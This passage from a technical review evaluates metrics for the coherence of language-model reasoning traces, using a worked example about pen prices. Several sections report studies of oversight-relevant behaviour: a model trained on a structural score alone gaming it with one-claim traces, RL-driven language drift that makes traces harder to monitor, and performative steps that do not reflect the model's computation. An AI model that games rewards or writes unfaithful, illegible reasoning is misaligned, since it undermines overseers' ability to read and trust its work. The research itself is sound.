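Some metrics don't check inferences at all. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) score a trace by the role that each sentence plays. Six of their roles come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument:

- claim, a conclusion or assertion
- data, a fact or given information
- warrant, the reasoning that connects data to a claim
- backing, such as a theorem that supports a warrant
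- qualifier, an expression of certainty or doubt
- rebuttal, a counterargument or exception

The other two labels, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking. A small language model assigns each sentence any number of the labels.

The first part of the score, state validity (V), compares each sentence's labels with a list of allowed combinations. For each sentence, it takes the closest allowed combination and divides the number of shared labels by the number of labels in either set. V is the average over sentences. A claim on its own gets 1, a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5, and monitoring on its own gets 0. The second part, transition coherence, counts good moves between neighbouring sentences, such as data to claim, and bad ones, such as monitoring to qualifier:

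C = ½[(good − bad) / total + 1]

The final score is 0.7V + 0.3C.

If the model labels the two sentences of the even-number trace as data and claim, both labels are allowed and the transition is good, so V, C and the final score are all 1. Suppose the sound trace includes the sentence "Let me check that Ana bought 4 pens", and its labels are data, claim, monitoring, claim, claim. V is 0.8, two of the four transitions are good, so C is 0.75, and the final score is about 0.79. The even-number trace is a non sequitur, but it scores higher than the sound trace because it has the form of an argument and no monitoring sentence.

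Kim and Yang give a similar example from a psychology question, in which a model correctly diagnoses schizophreniform disorder but its trace scores only 0.42. One sentence rules out another diagnosis because the patient has had no acute stressor. This step is valid and useful, but it gets no credit for state validity because it is a rebuttal. In a chemistry example, a trace with a false premise about reaction rates scores 0.86 and reaches the wrong answer. The high score is right for a purely structural metric, since the later steps follow from the premise, though Kim and Yang count it as a false positive.

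Across 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average TRACE score correlated at 0.74 with accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kim and Yang tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the ones that correlated best with accuracy. Difficulty could also produce a correlation, since models hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard questions. Within subject areas, right answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than wrong ones on average.

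The TRACE score's limits are clearest when it is used as a reward. When Kim and Yang trained a small model on the score alone, its traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding a reward for length produced well-structured but factually irrelevant reasoning. The score became useful only when combined with a reward for right answers. That combination reached 84.7% on GSM8K, compared with 77.9% with rewards for accuracy and length.

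### Trajectories

Nandi and colleagues treat a reasoning trace as a path and ask whether it moves steadily in one direction. Their metric, MarODE, averages scores for coherence, quality and agreement with evidence.

For the coherence part, a language model turns each step into a vector that represents its meaning. A program then takes random walks between steps and is more likely to hop to a step with a similar meaning. The probability of hopping from step i to step j is proportional to

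exp(cos(i, j) / τ),

where cos(i, j) is the similarity of the two vectors and τ controls how strongly similarity matters. The coherence score is the share of hops, over 256 walks, that land on the step immediately before or after. In a well-ordered trace, neighbouring steps should be the most similar, so most hops should be short.

This formula has two weaknesses. Hops backwards count as much as hops forwards, so a trace written in reverse order gets nearly the same score. The score also depends on length. If all K steps in a trace are equally similar, about 2/K of the hops will land on a neighbour, which is 50% for four steps and 10% for twenty. A trace with two steps always scores 1, because there is nowhere else to hop. The two-sentence even-number trace therefore scores 1, while the four-sentence sound trace scores about 0.5 unless its neighbouring steps are noticeably more similar than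 other pairs of steps.

The quality part averages two scores. One is a penalty for steps that share nearly all their words. This catches repetition but not the coin conversions, which use new words. The other, directional consistency, starts at p = 0.5 and changes according to

dp/dt = ρ(S − 0.5)p(1 − p),

where ρ sets the speed. S is high when an inference model thinks that the current step agrees with the one before. If e and c are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, S = (e − c + 1)/2. Since S is constant within each step, the equation has an exact solution:

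p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ρ/2) Σ(e − c)])

The final value depends only on the total of e − c over the trace. For example, when ρ is 2, one contradiction with e − c = −0.9 followed by two entailments with e − c = 0.9 each gives p = 0.71. Later agreement can therefore outweigh a contradiction, which could not happen if the score were based on the worst pair of steps.

With illustrative inference probabilities, the quality part is about 0.76 for the sound trace and 0.70 for the even-number trace. Averaging this with the coherence part gives 0.63 and 0.85, so the even-number trace scores higher despite its non sequitur. The average omits the evidence part, which needs source documents that the pens question doesn't have. Such short traces are an extreme case, but the effect of length makes it risky to compare any two traces with different numbers of steps.

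To test MarODE, Nandi and colleagues generated traces for 8,600 political claims and damaged them with up to six of 14 kinds of edit. Some edits shuffled steps or added unsupported conclusions, and one inserted stray hyphens. Each edit, whatever its kind, lowered the quality score assigned to the trace by 0.1. MarODE tracked these assigned scores much better than ROSCOE did. However, several edits repeat or insert text, and if these also add steps, the effect of length could explain part of MarODE's advantage. Nandi and colleagues note that ROSCOE had reached perfect correlations on many datasets with its own set of edits, and that its scores fell sharply when the edits changed. This is a reason to be cautious about any metric's results on deliberately damaged traces.

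### Perturbation tests

Damage can also be part of the metric itself. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) address a common problem with LLM judges, which tend to approve text that resembles their own. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace after one of its steps.
2. Have a language model write a new continuation from the same point with a deliberate fault, such as an omitted step or a wrong operation.
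3. Ask a language model whether the original continuation or the damaged one follows better from the steps before the cut.
4. Repeat for other cuts and other faults, and record the share of comparisons that the original wins.

A judge's preference for a familiar style should cancel out, because a language model writes both continuations from the same beginning. Sun and colleagues call the result "intra-chain faithfulness", although it measures how coherent the steps are, not whether they reflect the computation behind the answer.

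The sound trace can be cut in three places. With two kinds of fault, that makes six comparisons, and the trace scores 1 if the original wins them all. The even-number trace can be cut only after "4 × 3 = 12". The judge might prefer the original to a continuation that adds 12 to 20 and answers 32 dollars, but prefer "So the change is 8 dollars" to the remark about evenness. The score would then be 0.5. If both damaged versions had used a wrong operation, the trace could have scored 1 despite the non sequitur, because a bad step wins whenever the alternative is worse.

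The misread price comes before every possible cut, so both continuations start from it and the original may win every comparison. That would be the right result for structure alone. However, FACT-E multiplies this score by a second score for a model's confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer, and the misread-price trace would probably score low on that. In the paper's own examples, a trace that mistakes one side of a triangle for the hypotenuse, and so gets the wrong length, has a combined score of 0. A trace that correctly finds that 1 raised to an enormous power is 1, but also cites the irrelevant rule that any number to the power of 0 is 1, has a combined score of 0.596. A reader who sees only the combined score can't tell whether a low value reflects broken structure or doubt about the answer.

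Sun and colleagues tested FACT-E mainly by using it to choose among several traces. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini reached 86.6% with FACT-E and 82.8% with a method based on agreement between samples. FACT-E estimates both whether the answer is right and whether the steps connect, so this gain doesn't show how well the comparisons detect structural faults.

### Measures of helpfulness

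Several other measures look like measures of coherence but respond to something else. One is conditional V-information, which is the amount by which a piece of text t makes the answer a to a question q easier to predict:

log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here g is a model trained to predict the answer with the text, and g′ is a model trained to predict it without the text. Suppose g′ assigns 8 dollars a probability of 0.60 from the question alone. The table shows illustrative probabilities from g after it reads one further step.

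| Step | Probability of 8 dollars | V-information |
|---|---|---|
| Each pen costs 3 dollars. | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 3 = 12. | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 12 is even, so the change is 8 dollars. | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| So the change is 8 dollars. | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The bare answer scores highest and the non sequitur second, because stating an answer is the surest way to make it easy to predict. Lee and Hockenmaier therefore treat V-information as a measure of utility, though they note that ReCEval uses it alongside entailment to judge validity.

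*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) measures how helpful a model's trace is by giving it to a second model. Verifiability is the share of questions on which the second model, after reading the trace, gives the same answer as the first. Reusability covers only questions that the first model answered correctly. It is the share of these on which the trace corrects a second model that was wrong, or a corrupted version of the trace misleads a second model that was right. For example, if the second model is corrected on three of ten such questions and misled on five, reusability is 80%.

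Both measures differ from accuracy. Of four models tested on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3.1 had the lowest accuracy (82%) and the highest reusability (65%), while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy (95%) and the lowest reusability (34%). Neither measure checks the argument. Aggarwal and colleagues compare a highly reusable trace to a great orator's speech, which can persuade people to stop thinking for themselves. A trace consisting only of "So the change is 8 dollars" should score very well on verifiability, because the second model only has to copy the answer.

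### Model confidence

Developers who want to avoid running a separate checker sometimes select the trace that a model assigns the highest probability. A typical confidence score is the average of log p(token | question, earlier tokens) over all tokens in the trace. In principle, a step that doesn't follow should be improbable and so lower the score.

Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* by sampling ten traces per question from each of three models and selecting the one with the highest confidence. They then shuffled the sentences of every trace, recalculated the scores and selected again. The share of right answers, averaged over the three models and five benchmarks in their table, fell only from 38.7% to 38.3%. Hiding earlier steps from the model while it scored each step reduced the share to 37.3%, and hiding the question as well reduced it to 36.6%.

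These figures measure which trace is selected, not how much its confidence score changes. If shuffling lowers the average log probability of the sound trace from −0.20 to −0.32, and that of the misread-price trace from −0.35 to −0.47, both scores fall but the sound trace still ranks higher. The result therefore shows that the order of the steps contributes little to the ranking, though the model may still assign shuffled text a lower probability.

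The averages also hide large changes in both directions. After shuffling, Qwen3-8B fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Phi-3.5-mini rose from 20.9% to 27.4% on AR-LSAT, a set of law-school reasoning questions. Each change amounts to about 15 questions. In at least one case, choosing traces by confidence had given little benefit for shuffling to remove. Kim and Kim report that Phi's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 21.7% when traces were chosen by confidence, below its average of 23.9% when they were chosen at random.

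The paper's figures are also inconsistent. One table gives Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K as 36.4%, while another gives the average for all three models as 90.3%. Shuffling still lowers accuracy only slightly in the second table, from 58.6% to 57.3% on average, so the main finding holds in both. The proposed remedy is less convincing. Kim and Kim subtract half of the confidence that remains when the model can't see earlier steps, to isolate what the connections between steps contribute. They report an improvement of 0.39 points, but in their table the new score does slightly worse than the old one on all five benchmarks when the traces are intact.

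A metric can also depend on the final answer without its developers realising. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) propose two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. One replaces each final answer with the correct one, the other deletes it, and both leave the reasoning unchanged. Across four benchmarks and five models, these edits markedly changed how well several existing detectors separated traces that had originally ended in right answers from those that had ended in wrong ones.

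Deleting the answer is a fairer test of a coherence metric than changing it, because changing it can make the trace incoherent. If a program changes the ending of the misread-price trace to "The change is 8 dollars", the last step no longer follows from the reasoning, and a good structural metric should detect that. Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, TRACT, was the most robust in these tests. It relies on signs of uncertainty such as question marks, growing use of hedging words, and disagreement in vocabulary between sampled traces. It doesn't verify the steps, so a confidently worded non sequitur could easily pass.

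### Agreement with human judgement

Nandi and colleagues compared several metrics with three human experts' ratings of 600 traces, 150 from each of four datasets. They measured agreement with Somers' D. Among pairs in which the experts rated one trace higher than the other, this is the share that the metric ranks in the same order minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

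| Metric | EntailmentBank (science) | ProofWriter (logic) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | StrategyQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, average | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| ReCEval | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MarODE | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

MarODE did best on three datasets and ReCEval on the fourth. MarODE's best result was 0.34, which means that it ranked only about 67% of pairs in the same order as people did, assuming no ties. On EntailmentBank, the figure was about 58%. The experts also rated clarity, repetition, grounding and overall quality, so even a perfect measure of coherence would not have reached 1. The LLM judge's poor results are weak evidence about current judges, because it was an older 7-billion-parameter model that had to output a single number without any explanation.

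For TRACE, the comparison with humans covered only the labels, not the score. Three researchers labelled the roles of 400 sentences, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.67, and the classifier matched their labels with an average F1 of 0.67. It was worst at recognising warrants (0.55), the sentences that connect evidence to a conclusion and so matter most for coherence. Kim and Yang also compared the TRACE score with GPT-4.1's choice between two models' responses, and found agreement on 64% of mathematics questions but only 50% of creative writing tasks, which is no better than chance.

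Human judgement isn't a fixed standard either. The two annotation projects that covered the same science explanations disagreed about whether a trivial step could be left out. A metric tuned to the stricter project would penalise a trace for an omission that the other project accepts.

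## When is a long, wandering trace incoherent?

Most of the metrics in the previous section suit short traces, in which every step is supposed to be true and to lead towards the answer. Current reasoning models write traces that include guesses, doubts, abandoned approaches, checks and restarts, often over hundreds of steps. A trace like this can contradict itself and still be good reasoning, as long as the model resolves the conflict and continues from the right claim. It is incoherent if the model builds on a claim it has rejected, leaves a conflict unresolved, or never returns to the question.

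### A correction and an abandoned attempt

In the trace below, the model drops one approach to Ana's question and later corrects an arithmetic error. The roles come from ReasoningFlow, the labelling scheme by Lee and colleagues.

| Step | Text | Role | First-error label | Used for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each pen costs 3 dollars and Ana buys 4. | Restatement | Correct | Yes |
| 2 | Perhaps see how many pens 20 dollars would buy. | Planning | Correct | No |
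| 3 | 6 × 3 = 18, so it would buy 6, with 2 dollars left. | Reasoning | Correct | No |
| 4 | That isn't the question. Try the cost of 4 pens. | Planning | Correct | No |
| 5 | 4 × 3 = 11. | Reasoning | Wrong | No |
| 6 | Wait, 4 × 3 = 12. | Reasoning | None | Yes |
| 7 | 20 − 12 = 8. | Reasoning | None | Yes |
| 8 | The change is 8 dollars. | Conclusion | None | Yes |

The first-error label correctly identifies the error in step 5 but doesn't show that the model later corrected it. Datasets that mark every step after the first error as incorrect would include steps 6 to 8, although all three are true. Under either scheme, the trace gets the same labels as one in which the model never corrected the error.

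A contradiction score is even less suitable. If an inference model gives steps 5 and 6 a 0.98 probability of contradicting each other, the trace scores 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. The even-number trace scored 0.98 despite its non sequitur. The model that wrote the trace could have avoided the low score by leaving the slip uncorrected and writing "20 − 11 = 9", which doesn't contradict "4 × 3 = 11" but leads to the wrong answer. Using this score as a training reward would therefore discourage models from correcting themselves.

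Two of the definitions that Lee and Hockenmaier collected have a similar problem. If a valid step is one that doesn't contradict earlier steps, step 6 is invalid even though it repairs the trace. If a useful step is one that belongs to a known solution, steps 2 to 4 are useless, so a grader can't tell a reasonable attempt from the pointless coin conversions in the trace about cents.

### Labels that allow for recovery

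In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much self-correction reduces the accuracy of existing checkers. They collected two sets of solutions, all with right answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model made mistakes and then corrected them. The table shows how often three 7-billion-parameter checkers accepted solutions from each set as correct.

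| Checker | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM | 79% | 27% |

Whether a checker should accept the second set depends on its purpose. It should not reject a successfully corrected solution if it is being used to choose an answer. A checker meant to find every wrong step is right to give a low score somewhere in the solution, but it should then recognise the recovery.

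To teach a checker to do this, Yang and colleagues also label the steps that follow an error. A step that builds on the error is labeled incorrect, and a step that corrects it or starts a new approach without errors is labeled correct. They call these cases error propagation and error cessation. In the pens trace, only step 5 would be labeled incorrect. If the model had continued from 11 to "20 − 11 = 9", that step would be labeled incorrect too, so the labels still don't distinguish an inherited error from a new one.

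An LLM judge applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training examples. The checker trained on them had an F1 score of 82.8 on individual steps, compared with 76.8 for the Qwen checker. When choosing among 64 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other checkers. The second result is better evidence that the rules help, because the step test probably favours a checker trained on the same definition of a correct step.

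Monte Carlo labels have the opposite problem, because a false step can pass if the completer later corrects it. Xie and colleagues tried to reduce this problem. The labels also become less stable as traces get longer. Yang and colleagues had two completers label the same 1,000 solutions, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions.

### Grading only what the answer depends on

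Another remedy is to remove the wandering before grading. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, instructs a language model to extract only the settled route to the answer. The model drops abandoned branches and statements that the trace later corrects, and keeps only one of two equivalent solutions. It may use the final response to identify the answer, but not to fill in missing reasoning. These rules would keep steps 1, 6, 7 and 8 of the pens trace, which any of the earlier metrics could then grade fairly.

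Grading only the route extracted from a trace works well for checking whether the trace contains a good argument. But that route looks the same whether the model found it on the first try or after fifty failures, so a developer who wants to know how the model searches also needs the rest of the trace.

ReasoningFlow keeps every step and labels it with one of eight roles, chiefly reasoning, planning and reflection. It also uses 14 kinds of link to connect steps to earlier ones. In the pens trace, a "backtrack" link would run from the plan in step 2 to the alternative in step 4, and an "attack" link from step 5 to the step that corrects it. An attack link can also mark a contradiction that the model never resolves, so the grader still has to check which of the two claims the model uses afterwards.

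Four of the paper's authors tested the scheme on 31 traces, with two annotating each trace. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for roles and 0.92 for links (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People who know the scheme less well might agree less. Language models then labelled 1,260 traces from five models, and another model judged whether the reasoning steps were correct.

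In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% were connected to a right answer, and 14.4% were connected to a wrong one. This helps explain why an error in a long trace is a poor predictor of a wrong answer. The exact figures are less certain, because the automatic links matched the human ones with an F1 score of only 0.646. The score was 0.869 when people corrected a sample of automatic labels instead of labeling from scratch. A missing link can make an error look unused, so the true share of unused errors may be lower.

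Even so, most of these unused errors probably lie on side branches. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which also represents traces as graphs, reports that branches rarely merge again and that most traces move forward in a line with occasional detours.

Lee and colleagues also found that models checked intermediate steps an average of 19.1 times per trace and finished answers 6.1 times. When a check led to an explicit correction, the judge considered 64% of the original statements and 84% of the replacements correct. If each correction replaced one statement, both versions must have been judged correct in at least 48% of cases. Many "corrections" may therefore be refinements, or the labels may be noisy, so a grader shouldn't assume that the statement before "wait" is false.

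### Exploration and derailment

An attempt that fails can still be useful, because it rules something out or shows the model what to try next. Some false statements are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false in order to refute it, and in a search by cases it assumes each possibility in turn. ReasoningFlow identified 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 related to search by cases, which together covered 41.9% of all steps labelled as assumptions. A grader should judge later steps by whether they follow from the assumption.

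To do this, the grader has to know where a new attempt begins. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) has annotators label a step as progress if it carries out the idea in the previous step, and as a pivot if it starts a new approach, often with "perhaps" or "alternatively". By these definitions, step 2 of the pens trace is a pivot and step 3 is progress.

The grader also needs a record of what the model has already ruled out. *ARBOR* (2026) keeps one by building a tree of results as the trace goes on. When the model rejects a result, the program closes that result's branch, including everything derived from it. It can then detect faults such as deriving something from a rejected hypothesis, or re-verifying a result when nothing it depends on has changed. The correction in step 6 is not a fault under these definitions, but using 11 in a later step would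 be.

By these standards, steps 2 to 4 of the pens trace are exploration, because the model tries an approach, drops it when it doesn't answer the question, and returns to Ana's change. If it had instead calculated how many pens 50 or 100 dollars would buy and never returned to Ana's change, the trace would have derailed. Exploration and derailment may be identical for several steps, so a checker that scores each step as it appears can't always tell them apart.

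*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) therefore scores a trace's overall strategy as well as its individual steps. It tests whether a model that follows that strategy can solve the problem, regardless of how well the original trace carried it out. The strategy in the pens trace, to multiply and then subtract, would score well despite the slip in step 5.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces average 4,418 tokens (words or word fragments). Labelling every step would have taken too long, so the researchers divided each trace into about 16 sections, each handling one subtask. Annotators marked whether each section was correct, whether it was useful, whether it introduced a new strategy, and whether any reflection in it succeeded.

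On average, 27% of the reasoning was not useful, and 67.8% of reflections were ineffective, meaning that they didn't lead to the right answer. These figures probably overstate the waste in ordinary traces, because He and colleagues deliberately chose traces likely to contain errors. They also count a reflection as ineffective if it correctly rules out a bad approach but the model still fails to solve the problem.

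The best LLM judge on DeltaBench, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of only 40.8 for finding faulty sections, and the best PRM scored only 29.2. The judges became less accurate as traces grew longer. The PRMs were steadier, but the test may have understated their ability, because it counted a section as faulty only if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. That would flag about 16% of sections if the scores were normally distributed. The judges are old by now, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. Most of the models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 on the former and 23 on the latter. This difference may still hold for newer models, because a reader can check a calculation on its own but has to understand a good part of the trace to see that its strategy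 is wrong.

### Giving up too early

A model can also abandon an approach that would have worked. Lee and colleagues found that 78.1% of the steps that reasoning models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 45.6% of those they commented on negatively. Doubt is therefore evidence of an error, but models also often doubt correct steps.

For example, in step 4 of the pens trace, the model gave up on an approach that was one step from the answer. Twenty dollars buys 6 pens with 2 dollars left. Ana buys 2 fewer, which saves another 6 dollars, so her change is 6 + 2 = 8 dollars.

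Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking and measure it in responses with wrong answers. They divide each response into "thoughts", which are separate lines of attack, and find the first one that could have led to the right answer. If a response has T tokens and the first such thought ends at token T̂, its underthinking score is

1 − T̂ / T.

In one response, QwQ tried 25 thoughts over 7,681 tokens. The first thought, which ended at token 411, would have worked, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. A response with no promising thought scores 0, because the model had none to abandon. A low score can therefore mean either that the model persisted with a promising thought or that it never produced one.

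On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average score was 65.0 out of 100 for QwQ and 37.0 for DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored higher (65.4) on an easier set of competition problems, although it got 92.5% of them right. Wrong AIME responses had 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between thoughts. Some of that difference must come from difficulty, since models switch more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong.

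Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong responses contain at least one correct thought, but this figure is doubtful. Two language models judged each thought with the correct answer in front of them, and one vote of full confidence was enough to count the thought as correct. In a validation test, this method wrongly accepted 18.2% of incorrect thoughts. If such mistakes are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of six incorrect thoughts is

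1 − 0.818⁶ ≈ 70%.

Many responses have more than six thoughts, so the judges' mistakes alone could produce a figure this high.

An experiment gives better evidence that models switch too soon. Wang and colleagues made words such as "alternatively" roughly 20 times less likely, relative to other words, for the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. The gains were smaller on graduate-level science questions (57.6% to 59.1%) and for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME (73.8% to 74.8%). Telling R1 to finish every idea didn't help.

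Some switching between approaches is clearly needed, but the right amount is hard to define. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers, but it treats switching as a core part of long reasoning and attributes underthinking only to frequent, hasty switches. A structural grader would need to determine whether an abandoned approach was still promising, which requires solving part of the problem.

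### Traces that are hard to read

All these methods assume that the grader can understand the trace. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes write reasoning in unusual or even meaningless language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese. Its developers found that penalising this made the traces easier to read but reduced performance.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why outcome-based training allows this. If the only reward is for a correct answer y to a question x, the expected reward depends on

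π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z), summed over all traces z,

where π gives the model's probabilities. Two traces that lead to the right answer equally often are worth the same, even if one is plain English and the other is gibberish. Sullivan and Koller prove that this training puts no limit on how far a model's output can move from human language, while training on written examples does.

They also prove that limiting this movement limits the reward a model can reach, and infer that monitoring may become harder as models improve. But their measure covers the answer as well as the trace. A model that writes ordinary prose but becomes certain of its answers also moves away from the human distribution, because that distribution gives wrong answers some probability. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a model that reaches high rewards with readable traces.

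Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on grade-school problems, either by reinforcement learning or on written solutions. Other models then saw part of each trace, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. Traces from reinforcement learning were harder to use when Llama or Gemma wrote them, but not when Qwen did. Sullivan and Koller think drift occurs when a model has to learn something new, since Qwen could already solve 61% of the problems before training and the other two could solve less than 10%. That explanation is based on a single exception and one dataset. Traces that leave out numbers from the question also do worse on this test, even if a person who had the question could follow the traces easily.

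Drift can make a content fault hard to identify. In one trace, Llama refers to the cost of a dog instead of the cost of grooming it. Taken literally, the statement is false, but the calculation may be sound if the model has only misnamed the quantity.

A trace that would score badly on a redundancy metric can be easier for a weaker model to use than a concise one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial traces from 12 open models to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models then solved the problem. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces were the most useful, even though they were among the longest and most repetitive. A model's accuracy had a weak negative correlation with the usefulness of its traces (−0.39), and the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for usefulness. But more capable models don't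 always write less useful traces, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate.

### Text that may do no work

Even a readable, well-organised trace may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this on seven benchmarks with nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. After each step, they used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, and the text as having reached that answer once it had appeared anywhere in the text.

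The alignment score is the share of steps on which these two signs agree. Suppose a model writing the sound four-step trace about Ana's pens is committed to 8 dollars from the first step, but 8 first appears in the third. The signs disagree on the first two steps and agree on the last two, so alignment is 50%. Alignment averaged 61.9% in the study but varied greatly by task, from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems.

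Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0%, the commitment measure barely changed while the model went on writing. They call these confabulated steps and interpret them as deliberation written after the answer has settled. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace off at a confabulated step than when they cut it off at a random one. The cutoff result is weaker evidence if confabulated steps tend to come late, because a later cut leaves more of the reasoning in place.

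If much of the text has no effect on the answer, a score for its structure can't show how the model reached that answer. The score may penalize a non sequitur or reward a flawless argument that made no difference. Premise graphs have the same limitation. Lee and colleagues compared ReasoningFlow's links with a measure of how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for another. The measure predicted the links no better than choosing the nearest steps. Structure still matters to a student who learns from the trace or an engineer who relies on its argument, because they use the text itself.

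However, the commitment measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect that a model has settled on a wrong one. In the misread-price trace, the model may be committed to 12 dollars from the start, but the measure would track only 8. It could also mislead by counting the text as having reached the answer, because the sentence "The four pens cost 8 dollars" contains the correct number.

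The confabulated category may also be too broad. A mismatch with a stable reading can occur when the model commits before the text gives the answer, or when the text has given the answer but the model's probability for it remains low. In the second case, there is no evidence that the model has committed to an answer. 85% of the confabulated events occurred without what Li and colleagues call premature convergence, in which the model commits at least two steps before the text states the answer. The 58.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how much deliberation comes after a decision.

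Finally, a check that finds no error looks much like idle text. If the model finishes Ana's problem and adds "12 + 8 = 20, so that is right", its probability for 8 dollars will hardly change, and deleting the sentence won't affect the answer. But the check would have exposed a mistake if there had been one.

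## Do structural and content faults have different causes?

Structural and content faults plausibly have different causes. A model may write a false statement because it lacks a fact, misreads the question or makes a calculation error. It may write a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones because it has learned a bad pattern of reasoning or lost track over many steps. Under this hypothesis, a model that writes "Each pen costs 2 dollars" has misread the question but can work out change, while a model that writes "12 is even, so the change is 8 dollars" has the right numbers but lacks the method.

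If the hypothesis is right, false numbers in a model's training examples should do little harm to how it organises solutions, while examples with disordered steps should teach it to write disordered traces. On new questions, content faults should become more common as the questions require more knowledge, and structural faults as the traces get longer. Researchers have tested the predictions about training much more thoroughly than those about new questions.

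### Flawed examples in a prompt

In 2022, models often needed a few worked examples in the prompt before they would reason step by step. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) damaged such examples in several ways and measured how well OpenAI's text-davinci-002 then answered new questions.

One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The sound version adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the question, to get 39. A disordered version shuffles the numbers and phrases of the sound one. An irrelevant version calculates how many inches a woman's hair needs to grow.

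| Reasoning in the examples | GSM8K, arithmetic (% right) | Bamboogle, factual questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Sound | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Disordered | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that relevance and order matter much more than validity, which is different from concluding that structure matters more than content. Every equation in the invalid chocolate example is true, and its faults are structural because the steps don't follow from the question. The other two versions also contain false content. The disordered one gives the sisters' total as 42 chocolates, and the irrelevant one gives 21 as the answer to the chocolate question.

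The traces that the model wrote after seeing the examples are more informative about causes. After invalid examples, nearly all its right answers still came with valid reasoning. After irrelevant examples, 15 of the 20 traces that Wang and colleagues inspected were also irrelevant, and after examples with shuffled phrases, 14 of 20 were disordered. The model therefore copied irrelevance and disorder but not bad logic. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had already learned to reason in pretraining and took mainly the format from the examples. None of the damage to the examples had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment may have little bearing on current models.

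Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed the content of the examples in the prompt. When they replaced the numbers with Greek letters, Google's PaLM-62B solved 25.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 27.4% with ordinary examples and 10.1% with examples that had no reasoning. Deleting the numbers removed the benefit of including reasoning. Changing the content did more harm in a task that depends on facts, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. Examples with invented players and activities, such as juggling paper cups as part of basketball, lowered the score from 93.7% to 79.7%, not far above the 71.1% without reasoning.

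### Scrambled digits and scrambled steps

The best-known test of the hypothesis is a training experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025). The subtitle of their paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, gives their conclusion: "Structure, not content, is what matters!" They used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate another model's traces. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the traces were 4,618 solutions to maths problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, all with right answers.

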